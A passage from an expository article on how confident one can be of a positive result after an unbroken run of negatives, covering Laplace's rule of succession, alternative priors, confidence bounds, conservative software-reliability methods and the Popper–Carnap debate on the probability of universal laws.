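*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* uses a different method that works even with finitely many outcomes. It keeps expected utility and first builds a scale of value with equal steps from a person's preferences. Suppose the worst outcome is at 0 and the best is at 100. If the person is indifferent between getting an outcome at 1 for sure and taking a bet that gives the best outcome if the next trial is positive and the worst if it isn't, their credence in a positive result must be 0.01. This method needs no coin, but the number depends on preferences as well as comparisons of confidence. The dispute over whether comparisons or numbers are basic is partly about whether ratios such as "ten times as confident" mean anything without such preferences.

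Other results concern people whose rankings have gaps. Someone who has just learned that "never" entails "the next 50 trials will be negative" should be at least as confident in the second claim as in the first, but may have no view on whether they are more confident in it. A full description of their beliefs therefore needs two relations, "at least as confident" and "more confident". Konek wrote that it was an open question exactly when a single set of probabilities respects both. In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Mierzewski (2025) answers this question for finite collections of claims and uses related methods to find axioms for comparisons such as "at least three times as likely".

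A person whose ranking has gaps can also be represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. They are at least as confident in A as in B exactly when every function in the set makes A at least as probable as B. Konek reports a version of Scott's condition, from work by David Ríos Insua and by Shiri Alon and Ehud Lehrer, that is necessary and sufficient for such a set to exist. It requires the person to accept any comparison that follows from the ones they already make, but lets them leave the others open. So numbers can still represent the ranking of a fisherman who has no view on whether "never" is more likely than a coin landing heads, though not with one number for each claim.

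### Consistent people who disagree

Koopman described the subject as the consistency of the comparisons that one person accepts at one moment. That leaves a good deal of room for disagreement about an all-negative run. Suppose that three people have each seen 100 negatives and rank the claim that the next trial will be positive against tosses of a fair coin:

- The first places it between six and seven heads in a row.
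- The second thinks that each trial is like a coin toss and that past results have no bearing on the next one, so places it level with a single head.
- The third thinks that a positive result is overdue, and finds it more likely than getting at least one head in four tosses, which has probability 15/16.

All three can rank every other claim in a way that obeys the axioms and Scott's condition, and with enough coin tosses each has a unique credence. The third person's ranking resembles that of the neighbour who knew the chicken's last day was near. If the third person regarded the trials as exchangeable and the series as endless, their confidence in a positive result could not have risen during the run. But the axioms for ranking claims do not include this assumption about how the trials are related.

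## How likely is a positive result after none in n trials?

Three people followed the axioms for ranking claims and reached very different answers after the same 100 negatives. If people also treat the trials as exchangeable and the series as endless, then by de Finetti's theorem their credence that the next trial will be positive is the mean of their posterior for the rate θ. Their answers can then differ only if their priors over θ differ. Statisticians have proposed standard priors for people who know little about the rate, and methods that avoid choosing a prior.

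The simplest estimate, which needs no prior, is the observed frequency, or the number of positive results divided by the number of trials. It is 0 for any all-negative run, and 0 is also the rate that makes such a run most probable. But 0 is a poor credence for the next trial, because someone who held it would bet against a positive result at any odds. The estimate is also the same after 10 trials as after 1,000, though most people agree that a positive result is less likely after the longer run. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, mention a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. In such cases the record suggests a low but nonzero probability of failure.

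### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. His answer follows in three steps:

1. As in the earlier calculation of the Bayes factor, the average probability of n negatives over all these rates is 1/(n + 1).
2. In the same way, the average probability of n + 1 negatives is 1/(n + 2).
3. The credence in another negative after n of them is the second number divided by the first, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The credence in a positive is therefore 1/(n + 2).

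A geometric argument gives the same result without calculus. Suppose the rate is the position of a point picked at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial picks another random point on the line, and is positive if that point lies to the left of the first one. After n negatives, the first point is the leftmost of n + 1. The next trial is positive if its point lies further left, which would make it the leftmost of n + 2. A new point is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 2).

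With r positives in n trials, the rule gives a credence of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will be positive, as if the person had seen one positive and one negative before starting. After n negatives and no positives, the credence that the next m trials will all be negative is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, an example Hume had already used in his *Treatise* of 1739. Laplace took history to begin five thousand years ago, counted 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics, including Venn and Keynes, ridiculed the rule. But Laplace himself added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

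The rule also holds for a finite series. Suppose an urn holds twenty balls and every number of white balls from 0 to 20 is equally likely. After ten black draws without replacement, the chance that the next ball is white is 1/12, the same as Laplace's rule gives after ten negatives. Broad proved in 1918 that the size of the urn makes no difference, and the Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier had found the same result in 1799. Zabell explains the agreement by showing that any given sequence of results has the same probability in both set-ups, up to the last ball in the urn. The earlier urn gave 1/10 because the person drawing from it knew that it held exactly one white ball.

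### Other priors

A weakness of the uniform prior is that its answer depends on how one expresses the rate. A person who knows nothing about the rate also knows nothing about its square, but spreading credence evenly over the square gives a different answer, 2/(n + 3). Jeffreys found a method of choosing priors that gives the same result however one expresses the rate. For a fixed number of trials, it weights each rate θ in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives the most weight to rates near 0 and 1. After n negatives, the credence that the next trial will be positive is 1/(2n + 2).

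Haldane's prior favours the extremes still more, weighting each rate θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It is different from his 1932 proposal to give "never" a separate weight. The prior is improper, meaning that its weights add up to infinity instead of 1. After n negatives, it gives a positive result a probability of 0, the same as the observed frequency.

All three are beta priors, a family with two parameters, a and b. Winkler and colleagues interpret them as equivalent to having already seen a positives in a + b trials. After n negatives, the credence in a positive is

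a / (n + a + b).

Laplace's prior has a = b = 1, Jeffreys's has a = b = ½ and Haldane's has a = b = 0. Bernard (2006) notes in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that Jeffreys's method also depends on the plan for the trials. If a fisherman had planned to keep going until the first positive, the method would set a to 0, and the probability of a positive result after any all-negative run would be 0.

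None of these priors makes sense for someone who knows something about the subject. Winkler and colleagues consider contrast agents, substances that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. A new one has caused none in 167. Laplace's rule gives 1/169 for the next patient, about four times the known risk of the old agent. The estimate is this high because the uniform prior puts half the credence on rates above 0.5, which no radiologist would take seriously.

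Suppose instead that an expert expects a risk of 0.0015, the same as for the old agent, and is 95% sure that it is below 0.0075. Winkler and colleagues fit these two judgments with a beta prior with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expert's credence that the next one will react is 0.00022. The table shows the credence each prior gives after different numbers of negative trials.

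| Length of run | Observed frequency and Haldane | Contrast-agent expert | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00033 | 0.0050 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.00050 | 0.0010 |

Apart from the zeros, every column falls as the run gets longer, but once a run is long, more trials hardly change the ratios between columns. Laplace's answer is about twice Jeffreys's after 100 trials and after 1,000, and it would still be about twice as large after a million. It is about 75 times the expert's after 10 trials and 24 times after 1,000. When n is large, the formula is close to a/n, so the ratio between two answers is close to the ratio between their values of a. The parameter a reflects how the prior treats rates close to zero, and a run of negatives can do little to correct it. The differences matter in practice when a positive result would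 be a disaster, because the expected harm is proportional to the credence.

### What counts as a trial

Laplace's rule requires a number of trials, but a period of time can be divided into trials in different ways. Suppose a camera has watched the lake for one year without recording the strange fish. If each year is a trial, the chance of a sighting next year is 1/3. If each day is a trial, the chance that the next 365 trials are all negative is 366/731, so the chance of a sighting next year is almost 1/2.

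| Length of a trial | Trials so far | Chance of a sighting next year | Chance of a sighting in the first year, before it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Quarter | 4 | 0.444 | 0.800 |
| Month | 12 | 0.480 | 0.923 |
| Day | 365 | 0.499 | 0.997 |

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe the same problem using two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a chance of 2/3. The other counts it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil trace the disagreement to the priors, as the last column of the table illustrates. Someone who treats all daily rates as equally likely starts out almost certain of a sighting in the first year, while someone who treats all yearly rates as equally likely starts out giving it a chance of 1/2.

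The choice of unit matters less when the record is long compared with the unit. After 100 years without a sighting, the chance of one next year is 0.0098 with yearly trials and 0.0099 with daily ones.

Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to let the trials become infinitely short. Divide an event-free period of length T into N trials, so that the next period, of length t, contains Nt/T trials. By Laplace's rule, the chance of no event in that period is

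(N + 1) / (N + Nt/T + 1),

which approaches T/(T + t) as N grows. The chance of an event is then t/(T + t), and it is the same whether one measures T and t in days or centuries. After one quiet year, the chance of an event in the next year is 1/2, and after ten it is 1/11.

They first tried a more principled approach, looking for a prior over the number of events per unit of time that stays the same when the unit changes. Only one shape of prior has this property, and it is improper. If no events have occurred so far, it gives a probability of 1 that none ever will, much as Haldane's prior does. To avoid this, they add one imaginary event to the record, which leads to the same formula as the shrinking trials.

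The imaginary event also weakens the formula, because it makes very low rates unlikely from the start. For a bridge that has stood for one day, the formula gives a 99.7% chance of collapse within the next year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the forecast period is much longer than the record, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event.

For such cases they point to Tom Davidson, who sets a to 1 and chooses b so that the chance of an event in the first year matches experience with similar things. If that chance is one in a thousand, then after 50 years without the event the chance for the next year is 1/1,050, whereas the time-invariant formula gives 1/51. The time-invariant formula makes the answer independent of the unit of time, but it doesn't take into account what we know about bridges or earthquakes.

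The result also depends on where the record starts. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. They got 51.7% using only the seven quiet years since the last one, 62.2% using the dates of the last three, and 55.6% using the dates of fourteen going back to 1906.

### Upper bounds on the rate

Instead of a credence, statisticians often report an upper bound on the rate. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which the observed run would have had a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

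θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a positive result is 0.259 after 10 negative trials, 0.0295 after 100 and 0.00299 after 1,000. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The approximation is very accurate for long runs.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) uses the same reasoning to find how many negatives justify the claim that the rate is below some small number. For a rate below one in a hundred, it takes 299 negatives. Chang's main point is that a finite run of negatives can justify such a claim, but never the claim that the rate is exactly zero.

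The bound assumes that the number of trials does not depend on the results. If the rate is exactly 0.01 and testing continues indefinitely, 299 negatives in a row are certain to occur eventually. A tester who waits for such a run and reports only that run will always wrongly claim that the rate is below 0.01. For such cases, Chang recommends confidence sequences, which give an interval after each trial and are built so that, with a probability of at least 95%, all the intervals contain the true rate. For risk estimates that change over time, Chang would also wait until the estimate stops changing.

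The 95% means that the method sets the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is not anyone's confidence in a particular bound. How confident a person should be that the rate is below 0.0295 after 100 negatives depends on their prior. A uniform prior gives a credence of 0.951, but a prior of 99% on a rate of 0.04 and 1% on a rate of 0.01 gives only 0.18.

Using the bound as a credence can also cause errors. James Smith, who co-wrote the paper on the contrast agent, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had tested negative before her, all of them correctly. Either Casey had the disorder, which affects about one baby in 250,000, or the test had given its first false positive.

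| Rate of false alarms used | Chance that Casey had the disorder |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency, 0 | 100% |
| Rule of three, 3/13,000 | under 2% |
| Expert prior, giving 1/14,000 | 5.3% |

The rule of three gives a cautiously high estimate of the false-alarm rate, which here makes a sick baby look more likely to be healthy. Winkler and colleagues conclude that statisticians should report everything they know about the rate instead of a single number biased in one direction.

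The rule of three also assumes that only one kind of event is of interest. Suppose a drug trial looks for 1,000 different side effects, each with a rate of 3/n. On average, about 50 of them will not appear in n patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies bounds that cover every unseen item at once. If there are M possible items, the simplest 95% bound is log(M/0.05)/n, which is 9.9/n for 1,000 side effects. Replacing M with the number of side effects that did not appear makes the bound fail too often, because the same data determine which ones are counted. If the number of possible items is unlimited, no useful bound that depends only on n is always valid. Colombi and colleagues therefore base their bounds on how often each observed item appeared.

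### A range of answers

The probability given by Laplace's rule depends on how people classify the results, as well as on how they divide time. Suppose ten nets have come up without the strange fish. If the possible results are "strange fish" and "anything else", the rule gives a probability of 1/12 that the next net will contain the strange fish. If they are "strange fish", "perch", "pike" and "empty", and all combinations of their rates are equally likely, the rule gives 1/14. If somebody thinks that the strange fish could belong to any of five species and counts each as a separate result alongside "anything else", the rule gives 5/16.

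Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, argues that predictions should not depend on such choices when people have no prior information. Walley's example is a closed bag of marbles in unknown colours, where nobody can list the possible results. Walley proposes the imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses many priors at once. (Dirichlet priors extend beta priors to more than two kinds of result.) For trials with two results, the model uses every beta prior with the same total s = a + b. If a is a share t of that total, the credence in a positive after n negatives is st/(n + s). Since t can be anything between 0 and 1, the answers range from 0 to s/(n + s).

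Before any trials, the range runs from 0 to 1. With s = 1, the lower end stays at 0 and the upper end falls to 0.091 after 10 negatives, 0.0099 after 100 and 0.0010 after 1,000. Bernard describes s as the number of trials needed to halve the width of the range, and suggests 1 or 2. If s were close to 0, people would learn too fast and end up with Haldane's answer, while if it were very large they would learn almost nothing. One argument for an s of at least 1 is that the range then agrees with the standard bounds. At the top of the range, where a approaches 1 and b approaches 0, the posterior gives a credence of exactly 0.95 that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

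The range can be interpreted as betting prices for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the next trial is positive. After 1,000 negatives and with s = 1, the person would pay nothing for the ticket but would sell it for any price above about $1. At prices in between, the person is undecided.

de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, show that the lower end has to be 0. In any coherent method whose predictions do not depend on the classification, the lower probability of an event that has never occurred is 0, however long the run. Two extreme methods also meet these conditions. In one, the range stays at 0 to 1 forever. In the other, Haldane's, the upper end is 0 as well, so the person would bet at any odds against something not yet seen. To learn at a sensible speed, people have to add some further assumption, such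 as a value for s. In their 2015 paper on coherent prediction, de Cooman and colleagues also disproved a conjecture that the imprecise Dirichlet model is the only method that satisfies this requirement and a related one about restricting attention to some of the categories.

The range leaves out much of what a person believes. After 100 nets without a strange fish, a shopping trolley or a mermaid, it runs from 0 to 1/101 for each, though most people are more confident that the next net will bring up a trolley than a mermaid. The upper ends are not credences, because they are not additive. For "a strange fish, a trolley or a mermaid", the upper end is also 1/101, not 3/101. Walley intended the model for people without prior information, and for them the range shows how far the run alone restricts their credences.

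Even this depends on a perfect test. Suppose a blood test misses one infected sample in a million. Some priors in the set put nearly all their weight on infection rates very close to 1. If the test were perfect, a negative would be almost impossible at such rates, so a single one would all but rule them out. But because the test can miss infections, any number of negatives is possible even when every sample is infected, and priors with enough weight near 1 will hardly change. The upper probability that the next sample is infected therefore remains 1 after any number of negatives.

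### Worst cases in software testing

Engineers who assess safety software regularly face all-negative runs. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Each such demand is a trial, and a failure to respond is a positive result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues mention in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Under a uniform prior, the credence that the rate is below one in a thousand is also 99%.

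Engineers often have other evidence as well, such as checks on the code, but can't turn it into a complete prior. Bishop and colleagues had seen some of them reason informally that 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000 makes it safe to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000. The approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference tests such reasoning by fixing only the features of the prior that the assessor can defend, then finding the prior with those features that gives the worst prediction. Here that prior puts 99% of the credence on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 1% on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 100, ten times the rate the engineers thought it safe to assume.

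A run of successful demands quickly rules out such extreme possibilities. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask the assessor for just one number, the prior credence P that the software has no faults that matter, which would make the rate exactly 0. They doubt that experts can give more, since good probability judgment comes from practice with quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers have, and software experts see few comparable products fail. They prove that the worst prior puts the remaining credence on a single rate q. After n demands without failure, the chance of no failure in the next m is then

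[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and the assessor uses the value of q that makes this smallest. The worst q is neither very high nor very low. If it were near 1, a few successes would show that the software was almost certainly free of faults, and if it were near 0, failures would hardly ever happen. So a prior that looks pessimistic before testing can lead to optimism afterwards.

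For example, suppose the prior credence in fault-free software is 0.5 and a fleet of cars has used it for a year without a failure. The chance that the same fleet goes another year without a failure is then at least 83%. With a prior credence of 0.9, it is at least 97%. For longer forecasts, this lower bound falls towards the prior credence.

The next table compares two of the earlier answers with the worst-case chance of a positive on the next trial when half the prior is on a rate of 0.

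| Length of run | Worst case with half the prior on 0 | Jeffreys | Imprecise Dirichlet model, upper end (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.00028 | 0.00050 | 0.0010 |

The worst case is lower than Jeffreys's ordinary answer because giving a credence of 0.5 to a rate of 0 is a strong assumption. A worst-case number is only as cautious as the assumptions the assessor has fixed.

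Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead have the assessor state how much credence falls in each of several intervals of rates. They tested three claims about future demands, each of which requires 4,602 demands without failure under a uniform prior. One claim is that the next 46 demands have a 99% chance of succeeding. They then kept only the credence that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, and assumed the worst case for how it is spread within each. The number of demands needed rose to between 39,294 and 51,882, depending on the claim and the intervals. Most of the apparent strength of 4,602 successes therefore came from the unjustified assumption that credence is spread evenly within the intervals.

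### Whether the bounds measure belief

Laplace's rule gives the credence of a person who finds all rates equally likely, and the expert prior for the contrast agent gives the credence of someone who shares the experts' expectations. The bounds, however, come from worst-case priors, and Salako and Muhammad write that these do not represent the assessor's beliefs as such. Under these priors, most rates are impossible, though the assessor has no reason to rule them out. The assessor's beliefs are expressed by the credences for the intervals, and the bound follows from those credences.

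The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Suppose that half the prior is on a rate of 0 and that 1,000 trials have all been negative. The worst place for the other half is a rate of about 0.0013 if the question is about the next trial, and about 0.0009 if it is about the next 1,000. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against using the worst-case prior for one claim to get a supposedly cautious answer about another.

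Salako and Muhammad show that worst-case bounds of this kind approach the answer from the full prior as the assessor divides the rates into more intervals and gives a credence for each. They also note that finer intervals do not remove the need to assume that each demand is independent of the others. In earlier work by Salako and a co-author, even a small correlation between successive demands changed the worst-case results considerably.

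## How likely is it that a positive result never occurs?

On Laplace's uniform prior, a person who has seen n negatives has a credence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will be negative, which approaches 1 as n grows. Their credence that the next m trials will all be negative is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks as m grows and equals one half when m = n + 1. So after 1,000 negatives, they think it as likely as not that a positive result will occur within the next 1,001 trials.

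| Length of run | Next trial negative | Next n + 1 trials negative | Next million trials negative | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |

The last column follows from the formula. If a positive result never occurs, the next m trials will be negative, whatever m is, so nobody should be more confident in "never" than in m more negatives. Under the formula, the credence in m more negatives approaches zero as m grows, so the credence in "never" has to be zero.

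The credence in "never" is zero because of the prior. By de Finetti's theorem, this credence is the weight the prior puts on a rate of exactly 0. A prior that spreads its weight smoothly over all rates, as Jeffreys's prior and the contrast-agent expert's prior do, puts no weight on any single rate. After 1,000 negatives, the Bayes factor for "never" against a uniform spread of rates is 1,001, but the prior odds are zero, so the posterior odds are zero too.

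Claims that the rate is merely low do not have this problem. With the uniform prior, the credence that the rate is below one in a hundred is 0.64 after 100 negatives and 0.99996 after 1,000. In 1959, Darlington proposed a similar approach to how laws are confirmed, which estimates an interval instead of giving the law itself a degree of confirmation.

The difficulty also arises when the series is finite. Suppose an urn holds N balls and every number of white balls from 0 to N is equally likely. The initial credence that all N are black is 1/(N + 1), and the initial credence that the first n draws will be black is 1/(n + 1). After n black draws, the credence that the urn holds no white balls is the first divided by the second, or (n + 1)/(N + 1). After ten black draws, this is 0.52 for an urn of twenty balls and about 1 in 91,000 for an urn of a million.

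### Accepting the zero

Some early writers defended the result by arguing that no run of successes, however long, justifies expecting arbitrarily many more. Zabell calls this defence "stonewalling" and finds it in Richard Price's 1764 appendix to Bayes's essay and in a 1774 paper by Laplace. Augustus De Morgan, the mathematician who popularised Laplace's work in England, wrote in 1838 that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time.

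De Morgan returned to the problem in 1847 with an example. If 100 instances have all been alike and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being the same. He conceded that this was "at variance with all our notions". He explained that people's notions rest on more than the observed instances, because people also believe that uniform laws govern nature. With that belief, a single instance can count for as much as many would without it. He therefore described the rule's probabilities as minima, which other knowledge can raise.

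Other writers thought that the result discredited the whole approach. Zabell traces this complaint at least as far back as the German philosopher J. J. Fries in 1842. Another German philosopher, Bobeck, calculated that Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises make it no more than 2/3 probable that the sun will rise every day for another four thousand. The correct figure is 0.56. When Broad published the urn calculation in 1918, many saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. Jeffreys later wrote that Laplace's low credences in long runs did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's".

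### Popper's argument

Popper argued that every universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe, and not only on Laplace's prior. He meant logical probability, which is supposed to depend on the logical relations between statements and not on anyone's opinion. Applied to the running example, the argument has three premises:

1. If the trials go on forever, "never" amounts to the claim that trial 1 is negative, and trial 2, and so on without end. Its probability is therefore the limit of the probability that the first k trials are negative, as k grows.
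2. Each trial has the same probability p of being negative, and p is less than 1, because logic does not rule out a positive result.
3. The trials are independent, because the result of one has no logical bearing on the result of another.

If trials are independent and each has probability p of being negative, the probability of k negatives in k trials is p^k. When p is below 1, this tends to zero as k grows. If p is 0.99, the probability is 0.37 for 100 trials and 0.00004 for 1,000. By Bayes' theorem, a claim with a prior probability of zero still has a probability of zero after any evidence with a probability above zero.

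Popper defended the independence premise by saying that any alternative would add an ad hoc assumption that the trials are connected, which would be a claim about the world rather than logic. Colin Howson argued in 1973 that the logical probability of laws need not be zero, and the first two premises alone do not make it zero. For example, a prior could put half its weight on a rate of 0 and spread the other half evenly over all rates. Each trial in the endless series then has the same probability of being negative, 0.75. But the probability of two negatives is 2/3, which is more than 0.75 × 0.75, and the probability of k negatives falls towards 1/2 instead of zero as k grows.

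So the argument depends on the trials being independent, in which case we could learn nothing about later trials from earlier ones. It is hard to see why logic would require independence, since assuming it is as much a view about the trials as assuming that they are connected.

Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, also identifies three assumptions behind Popper's main argument and disputes the general validity of two of them. Rowbottom (2006), in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, replied that Popper was arguing against the idea that a law's degree of confirmation is its logical probability, not against Bayesianism. Rowbottom also denies that the argument needs an infinite universe. The refined version needs only some laws whose logical probability stays at zero however much finite evidence comes in, and Rowbottom gives an example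 from Newtonian mechanics. If evidence can confirm even one such law, confirmation must differ from logical probability, as Popper's own measure, corroboration, does.

That conclusion is narrower than the claim that all laws have probability zero. It is consistent with a person having a credence above zero in "never" because they think there may be no strange fish.

### Carnap's next instance

Carnap's own measures also gave zero probability to universal laws about an infinite domain. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* he argued that this matters less than it seems, because people who rely on a law seldom need it to hold everywhere. An engineer can call the laws behind a bridge reliable without being willing to bet that they hold throughout the universe. The engineer only needs to expect them to hold for this bridge, or for all the bridges of the engineer's lifetime.

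Carnap therefore proposed to assess a law by its instance confirmation, the degree of confirmation that the next individual will conform to it. Any object that isn't a swan trivially conforms to "all swans are white", so he added a qualified version, the probability that the next swan will be white. In the running example, both versions equal the credence in "next".

Instance confirmation gives every law a usable number, but that number is the credence that the next trial will conform to the law, not that the law is true. Popper objected that a law can score almost as well after it has been refuted. Suppose 999 trials are negative and one is positive. The law that every trial is negative is now false, yet Laplace's rule still gives a credence of 0.998 that the next trial will conform to it. Instance confirmation is a good guide when deciding whether to cross one bridge, but it barely distinguishes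 a law that has never failed from one that fails now and then.

Later philosophers changed the system instead. In Carnap's continuum of methods, the credence that the next result will be of a given kind depends only on the number of trials and how many of them gave that kind. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe how Jaakko Hintikka and others, from the 1960s on, let it also depend on how many kinds had turned up. The resulting priors can give positive credence to the claim that only certain kinds will ever occur. With such a prior, "every net will be empty" has a positive credence as long as every net comes up empty. Catching a perch refutes that claim, but "every net will be empty or hold perch" can still have a positive credence, and so can the claim that the strange fish will never be caught.

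### Separate weight for "never"

In 1919, within a year of Broad's paper, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys noted that one can avoid the zero by putting some of the prior's weight on the extreme rates. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth wrote in 1922 that pure induction achieves nothing without "some finite initial probability" for the generalisation. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, Haldane was the first to turn this idea into a specific rule, in 1932.

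Suppose the prior credence in "never" is 1/2, and that all rates are equally likely if "never" is false.

1. The Bayes factor for "never" against "sometimes" after n negatives is n + 1. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are n + 1 to 1, and the credence in "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 2).
2. If "never" is true, the next trial cannot be positive. If "sometimes" is true, Laplace's rule applies, and the credence in a positive is 1/(n + 2).
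3. The overall credence that the next trial will be positive is the credence in "sometimes" times the credence in a positive given "sometimes". Both are 1/(n + 2), so the result is 1/(n + 2)².

After ten negatives, the new prior gives a credence of 11/12 (0.917) that a positive result never occurs and 1/144 (0.007) that the next trial will be positive. Laplace's rule gives 0 and 1/12. The credence that the next 11 trials will all be negative is 23/24 on the new prior and 1/2 on Laplace's. The new prior's credence that all further trials will be negative, 11/12, equals Laplace's credence that the next trial will be negative.

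Haldane's estimate of the chance of an exception falls with the square of n, and he thought it more reasonable than Laplace's. His general formula, which allows any prior weight on "never", contains a slip that Wagenmakers and colleagues correct. As printed, the formula gives a positive chance of an exception even for someone who is certain there are none.

Before any trials, the credence that a positive result never occurs is an infinite product, in which each factor is the credence that the next trial will be negative, given that all the earlier ones were. The product is above zero only if the amounts by which the factors fall short of 1 have a finite sum. On Laplace's prior the shortfalls are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the credence is zero. On Haldane's prior the shortfalls are the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 0.645,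 and the credence is 1/2. Popper's independent trials have the same shortfall every time, so the sum again grows without limit and the credence is zero.

If the rate is a long-run proportion, a rate of 0 does not strictly mean that a positive result never occurs. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate this with the prime numbers. If trial number k is positive exactly when k is prime, then 168 of the first 1,000 trials are positive, and 78,498 of the first million. The proportion tends to zero, although the positive results never stop. But a person who regards the trials as exchangeable gives a total credence of zero to series in which this happens, so that person's credence in a rate of 0 amounts to credence that a positive result never occurs.

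### How far the answer follows the prior

Haldane's even odds are only one choice. If the prior credence in "never" is w, and all rates are equally likely otherwise, the posterior after n negatives is

w(n + 1) / (wn + 1).

| Prior credence in "never" | After 10 negatives | After 100 | After 1,000 | Chance that trial 11 is positive, after 10 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
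| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.501 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.910 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 (Haldane) | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 |

After ten negatives, the probability that a positive never occurs still depends mostly on the prior. After 1,000, everyone who began with a probability of at least 0.01 is above 0.9, while a person who began at 0.001 has only just reached 0.5. No run of negatives changes the probability for the person in the top row.

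The probability also depends on how belief is spread over the other rates, as the Bayes factors did. After 100 negatives, a person who began at even odds reaches a probability of 0.990 if they considered all other rates equally likely, 0.917 with the earlier low-leaning prior with an average rate of 1 in 11, and 0.667 with the one with an average of 1 in 101.

Jeffreys also allowed for the opposite law, that every trial is positive. In 1933, for a finite population, he gave a third of the prior weight to each law and a third to the rates in between. In an endless series, this agrees with Haldane's rule from the first negative onward, because that negative rules out "always", and "never" and the rates in between started with equal weight, as they do in Haldane's rule. If the two laws instead share half the prior weight equally, the Bayes factor for "law" against "no law" after n negatives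 is (n + 1)/2, and the credence that the next trial is positive after ten negatives is 1/78 instead of 1/144.

### Is the weight arbitrary?

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects to the whole repair, arguing that the weight on the law is arbitrary because the data cannot supply it, and that Jeffreys therefore solved "the arithmetic but not the logic" of induction. Costa follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information. On this view, a person only has to keep their credences consistent as information comes in, without showing that the sun will rise forever. A credence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) in tomorrow's sunrise meets that requirement.

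Costa is right that the data do not determine w. But the uniform prior behind (n + 1)/(n + 2) sets w to zero. Zabell points out that this is not neutral, since it amounts to certainty that the law is false. It also violates Cromwell's Rule, which Costa endorses and which forbids prior probabilities of 0 or 1 for any empirical hypothesis. Costa concludes that a rational scientist will find it close to certain, though open to revision, that the sun will always rise. A prior with w above zero can produce that credence, unlike Laplace's.

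Costa makes a stronger criticism of Lee (2025), which replaces probability with a measure of "confidence". This measure gives a law a value of 1 after any unbroken run of trials that agree with it, and 0 after the first that doesn't. Costa replies that this is a rule for when to act as if the law were true, not a degree of belief. It also gives "never" the same confidence of 1 after a single negative trial as after 1,000, although most people start from the idea that 1,000 trials are stronger evidence.

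### Goldbach's conjecture

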